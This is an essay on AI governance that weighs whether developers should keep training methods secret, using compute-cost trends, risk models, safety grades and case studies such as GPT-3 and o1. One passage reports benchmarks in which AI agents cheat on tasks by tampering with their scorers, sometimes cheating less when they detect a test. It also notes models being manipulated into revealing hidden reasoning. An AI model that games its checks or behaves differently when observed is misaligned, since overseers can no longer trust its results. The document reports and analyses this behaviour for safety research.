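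The basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and withholding a method breaks that assumption. The developer gets the performance effect, while outsiders get neither effect until they discover or obtain the method. Secrecy about training methods doesn't affect hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so access would widen slowly even if nobody published anything.

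### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, uses "catch-up" progress to mean the rate at which the compute needed to reach a known capability falls. This can be faster than the rate at which better methods advance the frontier, because a developer that is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of models that have already reached it.

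Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across thresholds was 16-fold per year. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted most was about 60-fold per year.

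For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher.

The method has serious weaknesses. The results for individual thresholds range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Scher selects the model with the least compute at each point, so a single estimate that is too low can set the trend. Errors in the data for two models had pushed an early version of the result to 200-fold. A wasteful model at the start of a trend line can also inflate the result. Grok 3 was the first to reach one threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. The figures mostly omit the compute used after pretraining and the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer.

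Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised several of these problems in the comments and also argued that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics considered wasteful, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah and Scher ended up with fairly close estimates. Shah agreed that the older estimate of threefold a year was too low and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, while Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

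Other estimates are mostly lower. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) got a median of about 10-fold from a similar direct comparison, with a range from 2 to 400. They considered that estimate unreliable and preferred the sixfold estimate from their statistical model. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. A fair central range for the catch-up rate seems to be 6 to 16, though the evidence doesn't exclude 3 or 60.

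The table applies these rates to the $140 million run, on the assumptions that each rate stays constant and that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years.

| Yearly efficiency gain from methods | Time until the run costs $1 million | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | 28 years |
| 3-fold | 3.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 16-fold | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
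| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

A well-funded criminal group might be able to afford the training run after about two years, and an individual after three to five. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) made a similar prediction. It used a forecast by CNAS, an American think tank, that training costs for a fixed capability fall about 1,000-fold in five years, and concluded that by 2029 training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car.

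These times are probably too short for the smallest groups. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain they estimated to two changes, both of which help more in larger runs. If future gains come from similar changes, they will help smaller runs less, and the trend should slow before it reaches a handful of chips. The table also leaves out data and staff. Some of the measured catch-up may come from distillation, which may not need any newly published method. The measured rate is therefore an upper limit on how much withholding methods could slow catch-up.

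Training methods that need less compute also weaken a safeguard that some proposals rely on. backslashN, a LessWrong user, describes a plan in which developers could safely publish their methods because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If a dangerous model needs less compute, the inspectors have to find more clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one.

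### How long a method would have to stay secret

Withholding a single method delays these dates only modestly. Suppose methods improve sixfold a year and one developer withholds a method that saves two-thirds of the compute. A small group would then reach the capability about six months later, according to the formula for a rival's lag with cheaper hardware included. If methods improve 16-fold a year, the delay is about four months.

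Secrecy delays the group by this much only if the method is still secret when it would have made the difference. For someone with $10,000, that point is about four and a half years away at the sixfold rate. If another laboratory publishes the method after two years, the first developer's secrecy will have had no effect on that person, though it may have held back rival laboratories for the whole two years. Secrecy across the field could delay small groups for longer, because it would reduce the rate of improvement.

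A developer deciding whether to publish a method for very large training runs should give little weight to misuse by small groups, unless it expects the secret to last for years. The safety argument for withholding such a method depends on who the rival laboratories are and what they would do with it. If a technique needs little compute and works on open weights, or if it applies to a small biological model, malicious users can benefit as soon as they read the paper. In these cases, the developer needs to judge how dangerous the particular capability is before publishing, even if no rival would gain from the method.

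## Spread of methods to less cautious developers and states

Publishing a method for very large training runs would help few criminals, but it could help more companies and states build frontier models. Each would decide for itself how many safeguards to use, and one that uses too few could cause a catastrophe even if most use enough.

### Why the number of developers matters

Suppose *n* developers can each build a dangerous system, and each independently has probability *p* of proceeding without adequate safeguards. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

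1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.05, this probability is 14 per cent for three developers and 40 per cent for ten. If each of the ten were twice as careful (*p* = 0.025), it would still be 22 per cent. Each would need a *p* of about 0.015 to bring it down to 14 per cent. The number of capable developers can therefore matter more than their average caution.

The average can also obscure one developer who is much more likely to proceed than the others. If nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of proceeding and a tenth has a 41 per cent chance, the average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one proceeds is 46 per cent.

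Even a well-intentioned developer may release a dangerous model, sincerely believing it is safe. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model people who all want what is best for everyone but may misjudge whether an act is harmful. Each person's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error, and each acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single person acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

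*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that people who understand this situation will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious they should be. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, instead of above 0. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. Developers could adopt the higher threshold, but commercial pressure pushes them to be less cautious.

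The formula's assumption that developers act independently is doubtful, because they watch the same rivals and may abandon caution at the same time. For example, there might be a 10 per cent chance of a scare, such as a sudden breakthrough, in which each developer has an even chance of proceeding. Without a scare, none would proceed. Each developer's overall probability of proceeding is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one proceeds is 9 per cent with three developers and 10 per cent with ten. Going from three developers to ten therefore barely raises that chance, although in a scare about half of them would proceed at once.

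The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but competition may make every developer less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's enmity *e* measures how much it minds losing; at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, two teams choose full safety, but the chance of disaster is 33 per cent with three teams and 80 per cent with ten.

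Extra teams also raise the risk if everyone's capability is public. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams lower the risk. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Developers with the same methods differ less in capability, so publishing a method could also reduce *μ*, which raises the risk in all versions of the model.

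The right calculation depends on the type of catastrophe. The first applies to harm that any developer can cause regardless of what the others do, such as releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. Armstrong and colleagues' model applies to a race in which only the winner's safety matters, so the number of developers affects the risk only if it changes how they behave or who wins.

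### Who could use a published method

The developers that could use a frontier method include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States; DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot in China; and Mistral in Europe. The Chinese companies' models are some months behind the best American ones. Ten is therefore a realistic number for the calculation, though not all of these companies have enough chips for the largest training runs.

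Chinese developers often release their models' weights. If one of them used a published method to build a stronger model and released its weights, people who could never have trained the model could run it. Malicious users can benefit in this way from a method for large training runs within one model generation, much sooner than if they had to wait for training costs to fall.

States could use a method in their own laboratories or through companies that work for them. These programmes are the hardest to count because armies have little reason to announce them. The distinction between companies and states is also becoming less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military uses since 2024. The US alleges that leading Chinese firms have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

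### How cautious these developers are

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. "Risk assessment" includes testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders test a model before release. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI.

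| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

xAI and Mistral scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, so these grades don't support a simple division between careful American companies and careless Chinese ones. xAI has a safety framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. The three Chinese companies have no published framework, and the reviewers thought their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation. Their caution may therefore depend on what their government requires, which an index of companies measures poorly.

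The leading developers have become less cautious too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous thresholds, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. This is direct evidence that *p* isn't fixed. A developer that will pause only if its rivals do becomes less careful as more rivals catch up.

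The index is biased toward companies that publish a lot, so a company that tests thoroughly but discloses little would get a poor grade. One of its six domains is information sharing, and four of the nine developers (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't answer its survey.

Tests of the models themselves avoid that problem. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards against misuse differed more than a hundredfold among four leading American models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI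 and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's two best models, 16.6 to 44.1 per cent for four open-weight models and 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. The open-weight models came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

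A model's score in the index doesn't measure its developer's caution. Scores vary widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Anthropic's models also varied, with Claude Opus 5 at 14.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 lower. Individual scores are also imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

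The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat when Britain's AI Security Institute tested them on hacking tasks. Some models may behave better because they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when it was told that it was taking part in a benchmark of agent behaviour.

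Researchers at the British institute think cheating comes from training and alignment techniques, not from greater capability, according to CyberScoop. The scores may therefore indicate how skilled a developer is at training honest agents. But *p* depends both on that skill and on whether the developer would delay a profitable model that failed a test, which the scores can't measure.

On this evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take more precautions than most of the others. The differences among those three are too small, and the measurements too rough, to justify withholding a method from just one of them. But publication gives the method to everyone, so a developer deciding whether to publish should pay most attention to the least careful organisation that could use it.

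### Whether the developer withholding a method is itself careful

A careless developer can make the same argument for secrecy as a careful one, and may sincerely believe it. Developers also disagree about what counts as careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which a developer can't recall after release. Supporters of open models see that as an advantage, because no single company can control who uses them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones.

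Part of the case for withholding still holds despite this objection. If any developer with the method could cause the catastrophe, limiting how many have it reduces the risk, even when the only one that has it is careless. For example, that developer might have a 20 per cent chance of proceeding without safeguards, and two careful rivals might each have a 2 per cent chance if they had the method. Publishing it would then raise the chance that at least one developer proceeds without safeguards from 20 to 23 per cent.

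The result reverses if the risk depends only on which developer builds the system first. If publishing the method gives all three an equal chance of being first, it cuts the risk from 20 to 8 per cent, provided that competition doesn't make them less careful. In that case, a careless leader that withholds its methods prevents safer developers from building the system first.

A developer that withholds methods because it says it must stay ahead for safety's sake needs much better evidence of its own caution than one that withholds them to limit the number of dangerous systems. It shouldn't rely on its own opinion, since the developers most likely to overrate their caution are also the most likely to find the argument convincing. It could ask whether it would accept the same argument from its nearest rival. Anthropic scored 2.66 in the index and OpenAI 2.28, on a scale that goes up to 4.3.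 A gap that small, based on the judgment of seven people, gives neither company much reason to think the world is safer if it leads.

### How excluded states might react

Secrecy might also push a state that feels shut out to start its own programme, possibly in secret and without outside testers. If withholding a method keeps three of the ten developers in the earlier example (*p* = 0.05) from reaching the frontier, the chance that at least one proceeds without safeguards falls from 40 to 30 per cent. But if withholding the method also provokes a new state programme with a 20 per cent chance of proceeding without safeguards, the overall chance rises to 44 per cent, which is higher than if the developer had published the method.

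There is little evidence on how likely this reaction is. The nearest cases involve nuclear weapons. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion and at first told nobody. After war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared Germany was already working on a bomb, and this set off the British project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Silence couldn't have calmed that fear, since he didn't know what the Germans were doing. But only four governments are thought to have known how to build a hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, so secrecy may have kept the number down.

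Withholding a single method probably won't change a government's plans. A state can't resent losing a method it doesn't know about, and the US and China already have other reasons to compete. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, days after its public release. In October, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). If withholding the method makes the state programme in the example only 10 percentage points more likely, it adds an average of 1.4 percentage points to the risk and removes 10.

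The objection is stronger against an announced policy of keeping methods from a particular country, because that country's government can see the policy and respond to it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Rival states may also see little difference between a company's secrets and its government's, now that the leading American developers seek military work. Sharing some technology in return for safeguards might reduce hostility.

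### Why methods differ from chips and weights

The reasons for denying chips to a state don't automatically apply to methods. A government can count chips and stop them at the border, and the buyer needs new ones every few years. Anyone who learns a method can copy it freely, and an excluded state may discover it independently. Chip controls limit nearly everything a state does with AI, but because they are visible, they also give the state a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Withholding one method slows a state less but is also less likely to provoke it.

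The case for withholding weights is different again, because it depends on what one finished model can do.

Efficient training methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If a state has a third as many chips as the leader, a method with a compute multiplier of 3 gives it as much effective compute as the leader had before discovering the method. Publishing such a method could therefore undo much of the effect of chip controls. But the shortage also gives the state's developers more reason to look for efficient methods themselves, so they may discover the method even if it is withheld.

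States can also catch up by distillation. According to Axios, American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. A developer worried about distillation would have to restrict access to its models.

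## How long withholding delays other developers

The best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones. This gap can't all be attributed to secrecy, because Chinese developers also have fewer chips and less money. The third premise of the safety argument concerns only the extra time a rival needs because a developer didn't publish its methods.

### Separating secrecy from other causes of delay

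Count the months from the day a developer could have published a method. With the paper, a rival would have the method working after *p* months. Without it, the rival first learns that something works after *h* months, when the leader announces a result or releases a product, and then needs another *r* months to reproduce the method. It might also get the method after *i* months through its own research or a leak. The delay that secrecy causes is

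*D* = min(*h* + *r*, *i*) − *p*.

Suppose the leader could publish a method now but instead releases a model that uses it three months later. A rival then takes four months to reproduce the method, but would have needed only two with the paper. Withholding the paper delays the rival by 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 months, although outsiders see a lag of only four months after the release. If the rival would have found the method independently three months after the leader could have published, the delay is only one month.

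Nobody can observe all these quantities for the same method, because a developer either publishes it or doesn't. The ideal experiment would give the paper to half of a group of similar developers and compare how long each half took to get the method working. The closest real cases involve rivals with as much compute and talent as the leader, or methods that need very little compute. In both cases, most of the remaining lag comes from missing knowledge.

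Even with the paper, a developer can take a long time to adopt a new method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that knew at once how to copy a rival's model would still need a new training run, which might take three months. A reinforcement learning method can be quicker to adopt, since developers can apply it to a model they already have.

The delay also depends on when rivals start training runs. If a rival starts a large run every six months and secrecy keeps a pretraining method from it for two extra months, it has a one-in-three chance of missing a start and losing six months. Otherwise it loses nothing. The average delay is still two months, but the developer withholding the method can't count on any delay.

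### GPT-2 and GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper describing the model but withheld the full weights, dataset and training code because it feared people would use the model to generate fake text. Six months later, two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version. They had rebuilt the dataset from public web links and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. OpenAI released its full weights in November.

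Two students with donated compute needed six months to go from a published method to a finished model. OpenAI's decision delayed access to the weights, but it doesn't show how long a method would stay secret, because this one was already public.

GPT-3 gives better evidence because more developers tried to match it. OpenAI's May 2020 paper described the model's architecture, size and data, but the company withheld the weights and training software. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's set of case studies for Rethink Priorities from late 2022, traces what other developers did next. Its database lists the dates, costs, compute and team sizes for nine models, including GPT-3, though many entries are estimates. To count as similar to GPT-3, a model had to predict text, use all its weights for every token, and be trained with at least 10^23 operations.

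DeepMind trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after publication. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed, mainly because it couldn't get enough chips.

Secrecy explains little of those 23 months, since most of what a developer needed to know was public. Cottier found that a lack of compute held developers back most, followed by the difficulty of hiring people who could train such large models. With $10 million for compute, a developer needed about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. A $2 million budget left so little room for error that only the top three to seven laboratories had the necessary staff and hardware. Training became easier as chips improved and engineers released better tools. Cottier estimates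 that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and OPT-175B's $1.7 million.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but according to Cottier they lacked the insight that larger language models would be so useful and that the gains from scale were so predictable. Cottier's best guess is that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier paper on scaling, another developer would have made the discovery six months later, with a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 18 months. This is the most direct estimate of *D* for any language model, but it is one researcher's judgment, based on compute trends and conversations with a few people in the field.

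The estimate also assumes complete silence about the result as well as the method. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools. Much of that publicity came after the paper was published, when users began to show what the model could do. A developer that hides its method but sells the product still reveals what its model can do, which is the information that helped rivals most in GPT-3's case.

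Developers can also withhold a result for a limited time. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Because of DeepMind's delay, outsiders didn't learn of Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3 appeared. Anyone judging by public announcements would have thought DeepMind was a year further behind than it was.

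### AlphaFold 2 and o1

In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 easily won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind outlined its design but didn't give the exact architecture or training details. Within seven months a small academic team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, it scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy on the contest's proteins, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The team trained it on 64 chips in four weeks, so missing knowledge was probably a much larger obstacle than compute. DeepMind published the full method in July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out, so the case doesn't show how long the academics would have taken to match AlphaFold 2 without it.

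The case closest to a present-day decision is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, previewed in September 2024. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step, and that accuracy rose with more training and more time to reason. The company didn't describe the training tasks or the algorithm, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

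DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released the finished version, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. It published the weights and a paper describing the algorithm, how it scored answers, and some approaches that had failed. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative. On Epoch AI's broad index, the May 2025 version of R1 scored about the same as the December 2024 version of o1.

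Other developers also had reasoning models within months. The Epoch AI essay reports hearsay that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. That timing is plausible for a company with enough chips and staff who had been thinking along similar lines, though a working technique still has to be turned into a finished product.

If DeepSeek would still have needed one or two months with a full description of the method, secrecy accounts for two or three of the four months between the o1 preview and R1. OpenAI presumably had the method for some time before the preview in September, and that time counts towards the delay too. But DeepSeek may not have worked out everything for itself. In a 2026 joint advisory on distillation, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek had been extracting reasoning abilities from American models since at least 2024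 to train R1 and the model before it. If so, R1 is weaker evidence of how fast a rival can rediscover a method, though it is still evidence of how fast a rival can obtain the capability. Later followers could read the method DeepSeek published, so their dates can't be used to estimate how long the secret would have lasted.

### How far behind the followers are now

Several organisations measure how far open-weight and Chinese models trail the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the best model at the earlier date. The best open-weight model also scores about 8 points below the frontier at any given time on Epoch AI's index. This is equivalent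 to about seven months of progress, since the frontier has risen by 14 points a year.

Governments run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same method. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figure, from October.

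| Measured by | Models | Tested on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

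The delay is roughly four to eight months, though the range is wider over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that aren't public, and found a lag of eight months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. All these studies compare released models, so they leave out any stronger model that a leading company keeps private.

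The difference in compute could explain the whole lag. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. By the earlier conversion from multipliers to months, a tenfold disadvantage equals a lag of 8.7 months if effective compute grows 24-fold a year. The Chinese companies lag by slightly less than that, presumably because they find efficient methods of their own and train on American models' outputs. Secrecy may still add to their lag, but the total doesn't show how much. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months. The pressures described in that article are export controls, chips and a crackdown on distillation, none of which involves unpublished methods.

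Comparing the large American companies with one another removes much of the difference in compute. In spring 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on Epoch AI's index. That gap equals three to four months of progress, and the margins of error overlap. None of the four had a secret that put its released models far ahead of the rest. But each company has its own secrets, and their effects may partly cancel out. If only one company had kept its methods secret, it might have had a longer lead.

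### How an unpublished method spreads

Staff take methods with them when they change jobs. For example, people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI left to found Anthropic in 2021, and they didn't need a paper to build something similar. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so researchers there can usually join a rival. Researchers also talk to one another, and one conversation may be enough to spread an idea. A full training recipe is harder to spread because it depends on code and data that staff can't lawfully take with them.

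Researchers who change jobs probably spread methods faster between American companies than from American companies to China. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction, so the leading companies also learn from those behind them.

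Distillation passes on a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such accusations can be hard for outsiders to check. When American officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

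Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek transferred R1's reasoning to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the distilled models are weaker than the original. On GPQA Diamond, a science exam, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while models trained on its answers scored 62.1 with 32 billion weights and 33.8 with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less. It also says a developer probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

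Withholding training methods doesn't stop rivals from distilling a model, which means training their own model on its outputs, though publishing the methods makes distillation less necessary. Restricting access to the model limits distillation, but users may still get more from it than the developer intended. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that the company hides from users. Withholding methods does less to delay a rival that can copy a capability through distillation, although the rival still has to learn how to go beyond the model it copied.

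Rivals can also infer how a model was made from how it behaves. Its speed and price give clues to its size, which is how Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the originals. Users could see that o1 took longer to answer and did better on mathematics, which gave other developers an idea of what to try. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had shown that it was possible. Rivals learn little this way about methods that don't change a model's behavior, such as one that cuts the cost of training by a third.

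Rivals can learn more from papers and talks than their authors intend, especially by combining them. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which public datasets, smaller models, software and partial descriptions gradually supply what the original developer withheld. For instance, OpenAI didn't release the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia published its own tools for training models of that size, and Meta used them for OPT-175B. Withholding therefore delays other developers less when some of them keep publishing related work.

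Finally, a rival may make the same discovery independently. Cottier thinks this contributed little to the spread of models like GPT-3, since no other developer announced one for a year, and the developers that followed had seen OpenAI's result. Today several companies have similar staff and ideas, and AI systems that do part of the research, so independent discovery may be more common.

Two mathematical results from autumn 2026 suggest that withholding a method may delay other developers only briefly. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, doesn't need exponential time. Many other results had assumed the opposite, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own proof that month, and its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model had found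 the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That question, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

These results are theorems, so they are only a loose analogy for training methods. Both companies knew exactly what they wanted to prove, and a computer could check whether they had succeeded. A developer looking for a better training method doesn't know in advance what that method is, and it may need an expensive run to find out whether an idea works. The release dates may also make the results look closer together than they were, because a company with a finished proof has good reason to publish when its rival does. Still, the date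 of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is hard to explain by imitation. If two companies' models can independently reach the same result at nearly the same time, they may also find similar improvements to training when researchers use them for that work.

### A range for the delay

A defensible estimate is that withholding a single method delays a capable rival by one to six months, with about three as a central guess. This assumes the rival has enough compute to use the method and can see at least some of its results.

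The o1 case suggests that such a rival needs between two weeks and four months to reproduce a method after seeing what it can do. Even with a paper, the rival would have needed some of that time, perhaps one or two months in the slowest case, so keeping the method secret after release adds between zero and three months. Any time the leader waits before revealing the result adds to the delay. A four-month wait, like OpenAI's with GPT-3, would bring the maximum to seven months. Few methods are likely to be delayed that long, because staff change employers and rivals make their own discoveries. Cottier's central guess of six months for complete silence is near the top of this range.

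The delay can fall outside the range. It may be close to zero if a rival is already working on the same idea. It could reach a year or more, as the upper end of Cottier's interval allows, if rivals don't suspect there is anything to find. Developers with little compute may take much longer to adopt a method, but they spend most of that time waiting for chips rather than the secret.

Each of these delays applies to one method, and the rival catches up on that method when the delay ends. A developer that withholds every new method can keep its lead, but only while it keeps finding more. If each secret lasts three months and the rival discovers nothing by itself, the rival always works with the methods the leader had three months earlier, whether those methods are large or small improvements.

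The lower end of the range depends on hearsay about Anthropic, and every estimate of how long a rival would have needed with a published paper is a guess. A more serious weakness is that in every dated case, rivals succeeded or nearly did, and outsiders found out. If one company had used a method for three years without anyone else discovering it, the method would not appear in any study. Such methods are most likely to be improvements to pretraining and to the use of large clusters, because these make training cheaper without changing anything users can see. For those methods, the upper limit of six months may be too short.

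## Whether a careful leader uses its lead for safety

If secrecy gains a leading developer three months, the developer could use them to make its system safe or to build a stronger one sooner. The fourth premise depends partly on which it does. The main argument that a lead helps safety comes from Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which Krakovna drew on.

### The options that a lead preserves

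Bostrom argues that openness brings more developers close to the frontier, because developers with the same algorithms and code differ mainly in compute and data. In a race that close, the leader can't pause to work on safety without being overtaken.

How a careful leader uses its lead matters most if developers can build part of the control mechanism only after the rest of the system is highly developed. In Bostrom's example, a team has an otherwise working system but needs six more months to design, install and test a way to control it. If the team takes those months, a less careful one may overtake it, and with enough competitors, at least one will probably skip the work.

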